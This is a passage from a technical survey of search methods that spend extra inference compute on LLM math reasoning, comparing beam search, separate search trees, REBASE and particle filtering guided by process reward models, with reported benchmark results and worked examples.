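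A larger budget can make this worse. Suppose that one step in a thousand contains an error that the PRM scores above every correct step, and that the steps after it inherit the high score. With M = 4, the faulty partial solution receives 4 rollouts, then 16, 64 and 256, so it can fill even the largest budget in four allocations. Over ten rounds, a search with 16 rollouts writes 160 steps and has a 15% chance of including such an error, while a search with 256 rollouts writes 2,560 steps and has a 92% chance. In independent sampling, the same error would spoil about 1% of the solutions, and these would usually lose a weighted vote. The vote at the end of beam search is a weaker safeguard, because the PRM that weights the votes also guided the search toward the error.

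Since the best method depends on difficulty, Snell and colleagues also chose the method separately for each difficulty group. With 16 solutions per problem, this nearly matched the accuracy of independent sampling with 64. However, they did not count the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 solutions per problem, eight times their largest search budget.

### Why lookahead did not pay

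A PRM score for a half-written solution is uncertain, and a few more steps often show whether the approach works. *Lookahead search* therefore has the policy model extend each candidate by up to $k$ further steps at temperature zero. The PRM scores the end of each extension, and the search uses these scores to choose which candidates to keep. Ordinary beam search is the case $k = 0$.

To account for lookahead's extra steps, Snell and colleagues counted a search with $N$ parallel candidates and $k$ steps of lookahead as $N(k+1)$ solutions. With $k = 3$ and a budget of 256 solutions, only 64 candidates can run in parallel. At equal budgets, lookahead generally did worse than the other methods.

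Snell's lecture slides, *Scaling TestTime Compute*, say lookahead did worst because its extensions use so much compute. The paper mentions this too, but it also suggests that lookahead, as the most powerful of the searches, exploits the PRM's errors most thoroughly. A comparison at equal compute can't separate these explanations. Extensions that used less compute would fix the problem if compute is the cause, but worsen it if exploitation is. Although the result rests on one policy model and one PRM, Wang and colleagues relied on it when they excluded such methods, as did Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*.

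### Dependence on the policy model and the PRM

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 with seven PRMs and policy models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy model, search became much more accurate as the compute budget grew when it used the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs. With Math-Shepherd and two PRMs from the RLHFlow project, its accuracy stayed poor and was sometimes worse than that of majority voting. Independent sampling usually worked best with those weaker PRMs.

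Liu and colleagues attribute this to PRMs scoring solutions unlike the ones they were trained on. Training a new PRM for every policy model, as Snell and colleagues did, would avoid the mismatch but takes a lot of compute. The mismatch also affects how many tokens a search uses. The two RLHFlow PRMs share a base model but were trained on solutions from different models. These solutions averaged 237 tokens for one PRM and 333 for the other. Searches guided by the PRM trained on longer solutions used nearly twice as many tokens at the same rollout budget.

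Stronger policy models gain less. On MATH-500, the best strategy Liu and colleagues found for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached 66.2% accuracy, compared with 39.0% for majority voting. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the best strategy reached 91.8%, compared with 87.2%. In the Qwen2.5 family, search was more accurate than independent sampling for the small models and less accurate for the large ones. On reasoning models, beam search over short steps has often been less accurate than plain sampling, although *Value-Guided Search* (2025) reports gains on such models from scoring longer blocks of text.

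The paper's title compares a one-billion-parameter Llama with a 405-billion-parameter Llama. On MATH-500, the small model scored 72.2% with 512 rollouts and the large one scored 71.4%. On AIME 2024, the small model scored 10.0% and the large one 23.3%. The large model had one attempt per problem and no PRM, so the comparison shows what search adds to a small model but not which model would do better if both had the same number of attempts and a PRM.

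An experiment in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to see how much of the gain comes from search and how much from choosing among finished solutions. Gan, Zhou and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B as the policy model throughout. Their search kept four partial solutions per round, with 4, 8 or 12 continuations each. They also used the PRMs for best-of-N selection. A single attempt scored 65.8% on MATH-500. The best-of-N column below shows the average across budgets of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128.

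| PRM | Best-of-N | Beam search, 4 continuations | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on step labels only | 76.0% | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.4% |
| Trained on final outcomes only | 77.9% | 73.1% | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 79.9% | 74.8% | 74.0% | 75.8% |
| Reasoning State Propagation (RSP) | 78.3% | 76.0% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

The PRM trained only on step labels improved accuracy by ten points when it chose among finished solutions, but beam search guided by it did worse than a single attempt. With a smaller version of that PRM, beam search accuracy fell to 53.6%. The step-label PRM and RSP differ by about 2 points in best-of-N and by 14 to 19 points in beam search, which is consistent with errors in a PRM compounding when the search acts on them at every step. The number of continuations mattered much less than the choice of PRM. Across the 13 PRMs that Gan and colleagues tested,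 going from 4 to 12 continuations changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +3.8 points.

The table also suggests that best-of-N, which involves no search, achieved most of the gain over a single attempt. Even with RSP, beam search scored within about two points of best-of-N, and with the other three PRMs it scored lower. The budgets are not exactly matched, so small differences mean little.

RSP improves the PRM by allowing for mistakes that the model later corrects. For each step, it estimates a probability $\alpha$ that the step breaks a sound solution and a probability $\beta$ that it repairs a faulty one. If $g$ is the probability that the partial solution was sound before the step, the new score is

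$$g' = g(1-\alpha) + (1-g)\beta$$

With $g = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the new score is 0.77. Setting $\beta$ to zero, so that a faulty solution can never recover, lowered accuracy by 3.3 points for beam search and only 0.8 for best-of-N.

### Time spent waiting

Beam search can't choose which candidates to keep until all of them have finished their current step, so candidates with short steps have to wait for those with long ones. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (Jeong, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) measured this waiting time with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and a seven-billion-parameter PRM on one GPU. The median share of running time lost to waiting was between about 20% and 55%, depending on the problem set and the number of candidates, and was higher on harder problems.

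With eight rollouts, search raised the accuracy of the three-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 from 60.60% to 76.24%, close to the 80.30% of a model ten times its size. But the baseline is a single attempt, so sampling eight solutions and voting would probably have produced part of the gain.

*Speculative execution* reduces the waiting by letting a candidate start its next step before the others have finished, on the guess that it will survive. If it doesn't, the work is wasted. With four rollouts, speculation raised the average number of active candidates per problem from about three to about six. It shortened the time per token when the system had few problems to solve, but lengthened it when there were more than eight at once. Jeong and colleagues avoid some of this waste by stopping a candidate as soon as K others have scored higher. That candidate can no longer survive the round, so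 stopping it doesn't change which partial solutions beam search keeps.

### Separate search trees

Diverse Verifier Tree Search (DVTS) prevents one line of reasoning from using the whole budget. Edward Beeching, Lewis Tunstall and Sasha Rush introduced it in 2024 in Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models*. DVTS divides a budget of N rollouts into N/M trees of M rollouts each. In every round, it compares partial solutions only within each tree and gives all M of that tree's rollouts to the best one.

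In the running example, let A and B form one group and C and D the other. A and C are the best in their groups, so the allocation is 8, 0, 8, 0. B gets nothing even though it outscores C. If the scores were exact, DVTS would produce 8 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.6 = 12.0 correct solutions on average, 1.6 fewer than beam search. But if A and B share an error that the PRM missed and the policy model never fixes, beam search produces no correct solutions, while DVTS still produces an average of 4.8 from C.

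The outcome depends on the grouping. If A and C had been in one group and B and D in the other, DVTS would have given 8, 8, 0, 0, the same as beam search. In an actual run, each tree consists of the descendants of one starting point, and two trees can begin with the same idea in different words. DVTS guarantees that the trees have separate starting points, but another model is needed to measure whether their solutions differ in meaning.

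With M = 4, a budget of 4 gives only one tree, so DVTS and beam search are the same. A budget of 16 gives four trees, and a budget of 256 gives 64. The earlier calculation assumed that one step in a thousand contains an error that the PRM scores above any correct step. Each tree writes 40 steps over ten rounds, so it has a 4% chance of including such an error. On average, that would spoil two or three of the 64 trees. In beam search, the entire budget could go to continuing from a single early error, so separate trees give the most protection at large budgets.

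The experiments mostly support this. Liu and colleagues report that Beeching, Tunstall and Rush found that DVTS beat beam search on easy and medium problems when the budget was large. Liu and colleagues then compared both methods with independent sampling on MATH-500. They classed problems as easy if the policy model's accuracy on a single attempt was above 50%, medium if it was from 10% to 50%, and hard if it was below 10%. The table shows which method worked best, or where DVTS worked well.

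| Policy model size | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 billion parameters | Independent sampling | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7 to 32 billion | DVTS | DVTS | Beam search |
| 72 billion | Independent sampling | Independent sampling | Independent sampling |

These thresholds are absolute, whereas Snell and colleagues split problems into five equal groups. Liu and colleagues chose absolute thresholds because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is right more than 80% of the time on 76.2% of the MATH-500 problems, so equal groups would have labelled as "hard" many problems that the model usually solves.

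DVTS can't move rollouts between trees. If half the trees start with an approach that can't work, half the compute stays with them until the end. This matters most on hard problems, where few starting points lead to a correct answer, and beam search did better on those in both smaller size classes. The restriction may also explain why beam search scored 63.6% on MATH-500 and DVTS 62.0% when Wang and colleagues used 256 rollouts and a one-billion-parameter policy model. DVTS still finished sooner, possibly because each tree waits only for its own candidates.

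### How likelihood-scored search loses the correct solution

In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove results about how many continuations a beam search needs before the correct partial solution is likely to survive, which experiments can't determine. In their setting, a solution has $L$ tokens and beams are scored by likelihood. The search can't read the model's probabilities directly, so it samples $n$ tokens after each surviving partial solution and estimates each token's probability by its share of the samples. It then keeps the $b$ partial solutions with the highest estimated likelihood. A reward model chooses among the finished solutions.

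Difficulty enters through the *token-level coverage coefficient*

$$C_t = \frac{1}{\pi(a_t^\star \mid x, a_1^\star,\dots,a_{t-1}^\star)}$$

where $a_t^\star$ is the correct token at position $t$. If the model picks the correct token 2% of the time, $C_t$ is 50. Despite its name, this describes a single token, whereas coverage in the sense of pass@N describes a set of complete solutions.

He and colleagues show that for some problems with the same coefficient $C \geq 50$ at every position, beam search loses the correct solution with probability at least one half whenever

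$$n \le \frac{C^2}{16}$$

and $b$ is between 2 and $n/2$. With $C = 50$, even 156 samples per step are not enough. With $C = 200$, 2,500 are not enough.

The proof uses a problem on which sampling noise misleads the search. The correct first token has probability $1/C$, and the rest is spread thinly over an enormous number of wrong tokens. The second position is equally difficult after a correct first token, but after a wrong one there are only two possible continuations, each with probability one half.

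With $C = 50$ and $n = 100$, the correct token appears about twice in 100 samples at each position, so the estimated likelihood of the correct pair is about 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. A wrong first token that is drawn once gets an estimated probability of 0.01, even if its true probability is one in ten million. Its continuation then gets about one half, so the estimate for the wrong pair is about 0.005, more than twelve times the estimate for the correct pair. Dozens of wrong tokens appear once, and together they push the correct pair out of the beam. Later rounds can't bring it back, even though it is truly the most likely pair.

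In general, the correct pair scores about $1/C^2$ and the accidental ones about $1/(2n)$, so the correct pair reliably scores highest only when $n$ is on the order of $C^2$. This quadratic growth comes from how the search estimates scores. With a perfect PRM, the correct token would need to appear only once, and 35 samples give an even chance of that when $C = 50$.

The theorem also requires $C$ to be much smaller than the fourth root of the vocabulary size. For $C = 50$, the vocabulary would have to be well above 6.25 million tokens, while language models usually have a few hundred thousand at most. The construction is closer to practice if each "token" stands for a whole reasoning step, since there are far more possible steps than tokens.

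*Confidence-filtered beam search* adds one rule. Before ranking, it discards every token whose share of the samples is below a threshold, which the theory sets at $(1-1/L)/C_t$. For a long solution with $C = 50$, the threshold is just under 2%. A token drawn once in 100 samples has a share of 1% and drops out. The correct token must also pass, so $n$ has to be large enough for its share to be close to its true probability. For a failure probability of at most $\delta$, it is enough for $n$ to be of the order of

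$$C_{\max} \cdot \max\left\{ L^2 \log\frac{2L}{\delta},\ \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\left(\log(e\,C_{\max}) + \left[\log\frac{1}{b\delta}\right]_+\right) \right\}$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest coefficient along the correct solution, $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero, and $\kappa$ measures the correct solution's lead in likelihood. The dependence on $C_{\max}$ is now linear apart from a logarithm.

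The guarantee needs that lead to exist. He and colleagues assume *prefix competitiveness*: at every length $t$, the correct partial solution must beat every other one by an average of at least $\kappa > 0$ per token,

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log\frac{\pi(a_i^\star \mid x, a_1^\star,\dots,a_{i-1}^\star)}{\pi(a_i \mid x, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})} \ge \kappa$$

This assumption is strong because it also covers a competitor that differs only in its last token, so the correct token must be the model's most likely choice at every position. A single attempt at temperature zero would then produce the correct solution. Under the strict form, the search therefore makes up for not knowing the model's probabilities, which a user who runs an open model can read directly. He and colleagues also give a weaker form that allows fewer than $b$ competitors of each length to break the condition, and it covers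 some problems on which temperature zero fails.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If the correct token has probability 1/8 and a wrong one has 7/8, a search that keeps one candidate discards the correct token at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. Majority voting fails for the same reason when a model's most common answer is wrong.

Where the assumption holds, beam search's advantage over sampling complete solutions grows with solution length. If the model picks the correct token 80% of the time at each position, a complete attempt succeeds about once in 87 tries for a 20-token solution and once in 70,000 for a 50-token one. In simulations with that success rate, best-of-N and majority voting deteriorated quickly as solutions got longer, while the beam searches held up. In separate simulations, filtering helped most when only 1% of complete attempts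 succeeded and helped less as problems became easier. The theoretical threshold depends on the unknown probability of the correct token, so He and colleagues also tested a practical version that discards tokens drawn less than 30% as often as the most common one.

Filtering keeps the correct solution in the final beam, but the reward model still has to pick it out. The bound on the total loss contains a term of order $\sqrt{\bar C}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error and $\bar C$ is the product of all the $C_t$. That product can grow exponentially with solution length, and neither more samples nor a wider beam reduces the term. He and colleagues prove that the loss is actually this large on some problems.

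## Dividing rollouts in proportion to reward scores

Beam search keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions, so a difference of 0.01 in a PRM score can determine whether one continues. An alternative is to give each candidate a share of the budget that rises smoothly with its score.

### Reward Balanced Search

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, introduced the best-known rule of this kind, Reward Balanced Search (REBASE). If candidate $j$ has PRM score $R_j$ and $B$ rollouts remain, the candidate receives

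$$W_j = \mathrm{Round}\left(B\,\frac{e^{R_j/T_b}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/T_b}}\right)$$

The formula has the same form as the one for picking tokens, but the *balance temperature* $T_b$ controls how the budget is divided, not how tokens are picked. The budget $B$ starts at $N$ and falls by one whenever a solution finishes.

The table applies the rule to the running example, dividing 16 rollouts among candidates A, B, C and D. The last column shows how many solutions would be correct on average if every score were exact.

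| $T_b$ | A (0.9) | B (0.8) | C (0.6) | D (0.5) | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.4 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14.2 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 13.7 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11.6 |
| Very large | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 11.2 |

Wu and colleagues used $T_b = 0.1$, which concentrates rollouts about as much as beam search with two survivors. That beam search produced 13.6 correct solutions on the same assumption. A split in strict proportion to the scores would be much less concentrated, at 5, 5, 3, 3. If A and B shared an error that the PRM had missed, REBASE would have one rollout left on C, compared with none for beam search and eight for separate search trees. Whether any proportional split maximises the chance of a correct solution depends on how far the scores can be trusted.

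The exponential depends on the difference between scores, not their ratio. At $T_b = 0.1$, a candidate that scores 0.1 higher than another gets about 2.7 times as many rollouts, whether the scores are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1, although in the second case the better candidate is twice as likely to succeed. This advantage compounds, so if the descendants of A stay 0.1 ahead of the descendants of B, they get about 20 times as many rollouts after three rounds, which leaves B's descendants less than one rollout in 16.

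Rounding matters at small budgets. A candidate whose share is less than half a rollout gets none, as D does at 0.1. The rounded numbers also may not add up to the budget. For example, if eleven candidates have equal scores and the budget is 16 rollouts, each candidate gets one and five go unused.

### REBASE against sampling and tree search

Wu and colleagues tested REBASE on MATH-500 with policy models of 7 to 34 billion parameters and a 34-billion-parameter PRM. In the comparison below, they chose the answer by weighted voting.

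| Policy model | Sampling | FLOPs | REBASE, 32 solutions | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% (256 solutions) | 8.70 × 10¹⁴ | 45.0% | 1.36 × 10¹⁴ |
| Llemma-7B | 45.5% (256 solutions) | 10.0 × 10¹⁴ | 46.8% | 1.48 × 10¹⁴ |
| Llemma-34B | 46.7% (64 solutions) | 12.1 × 10¹⁴ | 49.2% | 7.08 × 10¹⁴ |

The saving with the 7-billion-parameter models is six- to sevenfold, but the FLOP counts appear to leave out the PRM. For 32 sampled solutions, Wu and colleagues list the same FLOPs for majority voting, which needs no PRM, as for weighted voting, which does. Scoring a token with a 34-billion-parameter model takes about five times the arithmetic of generating it with a 7-billion-parameter one, so with scoring included, REBASE with Llemma-7B would need roughly 8.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. REBASE keeps its advantage over weighted voting with 256 solutions, which also requires scoring, but it would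 save hardly any compute compared with a plain majority vote over 256 solutions.

A second set of results distinguishes the effect of generating better solutions from the effect of selecting better among them. Each row below uses a fixed number of solutions, 32 for the smaller models and 8 for Llemma-34B.

| Policy model | Sampling, majority vote | Sampling, weighted vote | REBASE, majority vote | REBASE, weighted vote |
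|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36.1% | 39.7% | 44.1% | 45.0% |
| Llemma-7B | 41.0% | 43.5% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 35.4% | 39.5% | 45.2% | 43.7% |
| Llemma-34B | 39.9% | 41.0% | 43.9% | 42.9% |

Using the PRM only to weight the final vote raises accuracy by 1.1 to 4.1 points. Using it only to steer the search raises accuracy by 4.0 to 9.8 points but uses 16% to 41% more generation compute. Once the PRM has steered the search, also weighting the vote changes accuracy by between −1.5 and +0.9 points. The gain therefore comes from which solutions the search produces, and it can occur without higher coverage. REBASE generates more solutions from the approaches that the PRM scores highly, so a correct answer that was already in the sample can win the vote because more solutions now reach it.

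The advantage was clear on MATH problems of levels 3 to 5 and almost absent on levels 1 and 2. Llemma-7B reached similar accuracy to Llemma-34B with about half the FLOPs.

Monte Carlo tree search did worse than plain sampling at every budget. This method grows one tree by repeatedly extending the node $s$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(\text{parent of } s)}{n(s)}}$$

where $Q$ is the average score found below the node, $n$ counts visits, and $C$ sets how strongly the search favours nodes it has rarely visited. Much of the compute goes into paths that help to estimate $Q$ but never become finished solutions, so few votes remain at the end.

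These results are from 2024 and used policy models that solved only about 30% of MATH-500 on a single attempt, with a PRM up to five times their size. A small independent test was less encouraging. *Inference Scaling vs Reasoning* (Abdelhameed and Halim, 2024) tested REBASE on 128 grade-school problems and reported 12.5% accuracy at its widest setting, against 10.2% for the baseline, a difference of three problems.

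### Particle filtering

REBASE rounds the shares it computes, whereas *particle filtering* treats the shares as probabilities and samples from them. Statisticians developed particle filtering to estimate something they can't observe directly, such as the position of a robot, by keeping a population of guesses called particles. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) applied it to mathematics, with partial solutions as the particles. In each round, the policy model extends the particles (*propagate*) and the PRM scores them (*weight*), as in the usual search loop. The new part is the allocation rule (*resample*), which draws N particles with replacement and gives higher-scoring particles a higher chance at each draw.

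A strong particle usually appears several times in the new population, and a weak one usually disappears. Finished solutions stay in the population and can still be copied or lost. With REBASE's shares at $T_b = 0.1$, D would have a 19% chance of receiving at least one of 16 rollouts, whereas rounding always gives it none. The rule that Puri and colleagues print spreads rollouts much more evenly. It uses the exponential of the raw score with no balance temperature, so A, B, C and D have chances of 30%, 27%, 22% and 20% at each draw.

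They argue that sampling at random from all the fairly good solutions depends less on any one PRM score than searching for the highest-scoring solutions does.

With a budget of 64 and a seven-billion-parameter PRM, accuracy on MATH-500 was as follows.

| Policy model | One attempt | Weighted voting | Separate search trees | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 26.8% | 47.8% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
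| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.9% | 59.0% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 70.0% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 79.6% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

Particle filtering beats separate search trees (DVTS) by seven to nine points with the general-purpose models and by about two with the models specialised in mathematics. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, DVTS needed 128 rollouts to match particle filtering with 8. Puri and colleagues did not run beam search or REBASE, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from random sampling and how much from letting rollouts move between lines of reasoning.

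Repeating the whole filter several times, with one solution carried over from each run to the next, was not markedly better than a single larger run. On a subset of 100 problems, several independent filters of 16 particles did somewhat better than one large filter.

### What the population represents

Suppose that $\pi(x_{1:t})$ is the probability that the policy model writes the partial solution $x_{1:t}$, and $V(x_{1:t})$ is its score. Suppose also that after round $t-1$ the share of the population at each partial solution is proportional to $\pi(x_{1:t-1})\,V(x_{1:t-1})$. Writing the next step multiplies this by $\pi(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})$, which gives $\pi(x_{1:t})\,V(x_{1:t-1})$. Now let the weight be the ratio of the new score to the old one. Resampling then produces

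$$\pi(x_{1:t})\,V(x_{1:t-1}) \times \frac{V(x_{1:t})}{V(x_{1:t-1})} = \pi(x_{1:t})\,V(x_{1:t})$$

which has the same form as before, one step further on. By induction, the finished population approximates the policy model's own distribution multiplied by the reward. If the final reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the target consists of the model's correct solutions, each as common as it would be if someone sampled forever and threw away the failures. The match is exact only in the limit of infinitely many particles.

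*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) analyses this version, in which the weights are ratios. Puri and colleagues weight by the current score alone. That is correct if each score is the probability that one step is acceptable, because the product of the scores is then the probability that the whole solution is acceptable. But in the scoring method that worked best in their tests, the PRM scores the entire partial solution each time, so the perceived quality of the early steps counts again in every round. If two solutions keep scores of 0.9 and 0.8 for ten rounds, ratio weights favour the first by 1.125 to 1. The exponential of the raw score favours it by 2.7 to 1, and REBASE's exponential at $T_b = 0.1$ favours it by about 22,000 to 1 before rounding.

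In this view, the number of similar particles carries information. Suppose that 12 of 16 particles follow one approach, with a score of 0.5, and the other four follow another, with a score of 0.9. The target gives them shares in the ratio 12 × 0.5 to 4 × 0.9, or 62.5% to 37.5%. If the scores are exact, 62.5% of the model's correct solutions use the first approach. Merging the 12 similar particles into one would discard information about how often the policy model's correct solutions use each approach. These proportions are less useful to a search that needs only one correct solution, because a twelfth particle following the same approach adds little.

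The number of particles the approximation needs depends on the PRM and the length of the solution. Zhu and Lu measure the PRM's error by comparing the score of a partial solution with the average score one step later. An exact score would equal that average. They prove that for a solution of $T$ steps, the compute needed grows only polynomially with $T$ if this error is at most of the order of $1/T$, but can grow exponentially if the scores are not accurate enough. This is because errors compound. An error of 10% per step can grow to a factor of about 14,000 over 100 steps, while an error of 1% per step stays below a factor of three.

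Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the distance between the population's distribution and the target by

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2\,C\,(D+1)}{N}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $C$ is the most that a single step can multiply the chance of success, and $D$ measures the PRM's mismatch with the true chances. With ten steps, $C = 2$ and a perfect PRM, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes 20,000 particles. Practical searches use a few dozen, so the guarantee says little about them directly. Even so, when Golowich and colleagues ran particle filtering 100 times on each MATH-500 problem with 32 particles, it beat best-of-N on most problems. The theory predicted sampling error well in controlled tests but failed to predict accuracy in mathematics, where a larger mismatch often went with higher accuracy. A population that copies the target more closely is evidently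 not always one from which a system picks the right answer more often.

### Early scores and effective sample size

The first lines of a solution usually reveal little about whether it will succeed, so early scores should be conservative and close together. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, using 128 problems from MATH-500. They cut solutions off at 1,000 tokens, scored them with two PRMs, and estimated each one's true chance of success by completing it many times. The scores were consistently too high, and more so for the weaker PRM.

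When rollouts are divided in proportion to PRM scores, inflating all the scores by the same factor doesn't change the division. If a PRM gives 0.9 to two partial solutions that each have a 50% chance of success, both get the same number of rollouts, as they should. But if it gives one 0.9 and the other 0.1 after only a few lines, the first gets nine times as many rollouts even though it is no more likely to succeed. After a few such rounds, nearly all rollouts share the same beginning. Later scores may be more accurate, but by then the PRM is scoring only variations on a single approach.

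The usual measure of this concentration is the *effective sample size*. For weights $w_i$ that add up to 1,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of candidates when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single candidate has all the weight. In the running example, weights proportional to the scores are 0.32, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.18, which give an effective sample size of 3.8. REBASE's weights for the same scores at $T_b = 0.1$ give 1.8.

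Under the rule that Puri and colleagues print, no weight can be more than 2.7 times another, so the effective sample size can't fall below 79% of the population in a single round. The algorithm listings of Giannone and colleagues take the logarithm of the score first, which makes the weights proportional to the scores, so a candidate with a score near zero can be eliminated at once.

A low effective sample size indicates that the next resampling will concentrate the population, but the measure doesn't show whether an earlier resampling already has. For example, sixteen identical copies with equal scores have an effective sample size of 16.

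### Entropic Particle Filtering

Giannone and colleagues use this measure to decide when to flatten the weights. Their method, Entropic Particle Filtering, raises the temperature of the resampling step when the effective sample size is low, and more so early in the solution. For step $t$ out of $T$, the printed schedule is

$$\text{temperature} = \frac{N}{\mathrm{ESS}}\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

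and the algorithm raises each weight to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Take four particles with weights of 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, an example from the paper. Their effective sample size is 1.08. A tenth of the way through, the temperature is 3.3 and the weights become 0.55, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.14, which raises the effective sample size to 2.7. The favourite still leads, but the others now have a real chance of surviving.

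The printed temperature formula doesn't match the text, which describes a return to ordinary resampling (a temperature of 1) as the solution nears its end. At $t = T$ the formula gives a temperature of zero, so the highest-scoring particle receives every rollout, which is the collapse the method is meant to prevent. The algorithm listing in the appendix avoids this by setting a minimum temperature of 1. Leaving this minimum out of the formula should not have affected the experiments, which applied the schedule only in the first half of the steps and only when the effective sample size was at most half of N. Under those conditions, the formula's first factor is at least 2 and its second is at least one half, so the temperature is at least 1.

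The method also replaces independent draws with *systematic resampling*, which uses one random number to place N evenly spaced pointers along the list of weights. With 16 particles of equal weight, independent draws lose about 36% of them by chance in each round, while systematic resampling keeps all 16.

An optional addition, Look-ahead Modulation, generates one more step for each particle, has the PRM score it, and multiplies the particle's weight by that score before resampling. The algorithm then discards the extra steps. If A's next step scores 0.3 and B's scores 0.8, their weights change from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.27 and 0.64, so B now has the higher weight. Doing this throughout the first half of a solution would add about 50% to the compute, but the algorithm does it only when the effective sample size is low, which happened in 10% to 12% of steps.

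Running times were higher than these figures suggest. On AIME 2024 with 32 particles and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy model, Entropic Particle Filtering took 37% longer than ordinary particle filtering, and 53% longer with the lookahead. Flattening the weights needs no extra model calls, so the 37% increase probably comes from longer solutions, which Giannone and colleagues observed with their method. Best-of-N with the same number of solutions took less than half as long as either version. Giannone and colleagues' compute estimate also assumes that the PRM adds little because it reads a whole step in one pass. This saves time but not arithmetic, and most of the arithmetic in Wang and colleagues' measurements went to the PRM.

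The main test used 128 randomly chosen problems from each benchmark. The PRM picked the final solution for both filters and beam search, so differences among these three methods come from the solutions they produced.

| Policy model and benchmark | Best-of-N | Beam search | Particle filtering | Entropic Particle Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 57.81% | 62.50% | 60.15% | 66.42% |
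| Qwen2.5-1.5B, DeepMath | 20.31% | 21.09% | 22.65% | 25.00% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Omni-MATH | 10.15% | 9.37% | 8.59% | 10.15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 67.96% | 66.40% | 70.31% | 71.09% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepMath | 32.03% | 32.03% | 34.37% | 35.93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Omni-MATH | 9.37% | 10.93% | 10.15% | 10.93% |

The largest gain by far, 6.3 points in the first row, amounts to eight more problems solved. In the other five rows, the new method solved one to three more problems than ordinary particle filtering. On GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, the two methods scored the same with the smaller model, and ordinary particle filtering scored slightly higher with the larger one.

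A repeat of the test, described as an average over three runs, gives 60.28% and 66.31% for the first row, with error bars of about 1.5 points. These figures don't fit the stated design, because three runs of 128 problems can't average anything between 60.16% and 60.42%, and 384 right-or-wrong results would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. The direction of the difference is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

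On AIME 2024, ordinary particle filtering beat the new method with two and four particles for both Qwen2.5 models, solving roughly one more of the 30 problems. This conflicts with Giannone and colleagues' statement that their method's advantage is greatest with few particles. With 16 and 32 particles, the new method was ahead for the 1.5-billion-parameter model (20% against 10% and 13%) and level for the larger one. This makes sense if flattening the weights helps only when there are enough particles to follow several approaches at once. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model did better with the new method at every budget, scoring 33% against 20% with 32 particles. Giannone and colleagues also found their method competitive with or better than REBASE and direction-level allocation at most budgets on these exams.

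The maximum solution length mattered as much as the number of particles. On AIME 2025, with long chain of thought switched off and a limit of about 4,000 tokens per solution, Qwen3-1.7B scored 18.9% with Entropic Particle Filtering and 20.0% with standard particle filtering. With a limit of about 12,000 tokens, the scores were 38.9% and 26.6%. With long chain of thought switched on and a limit of 32,000 tokens, the same model scored 35.5% without search and 41.1% with best-of-N.

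## The allocation that maximises the chance of a correct solution

Beam search and REBASE both favour high-scoring candidates, but the user has to choose how strongly by setting M or the balance temperature. Wang and colleagues tried to derive the allocation most likely to produce at least one correct solution when the PRM scores may be wrong. They found that it depends mainly on how reliable the scores are.

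### A model of unreliable scores

Suppose that $k$ candidates share $N$ rollouts and candidate $i$ receives $B_i$ of them. Each rollout on candidate $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$. If the rollouts succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)^{B_i}$$

The search doesn't know $p_i$, so the model treats it as a random draw from a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1:

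$$p_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\kappa w_i,\ \kappa(1-w_i)\big)$$

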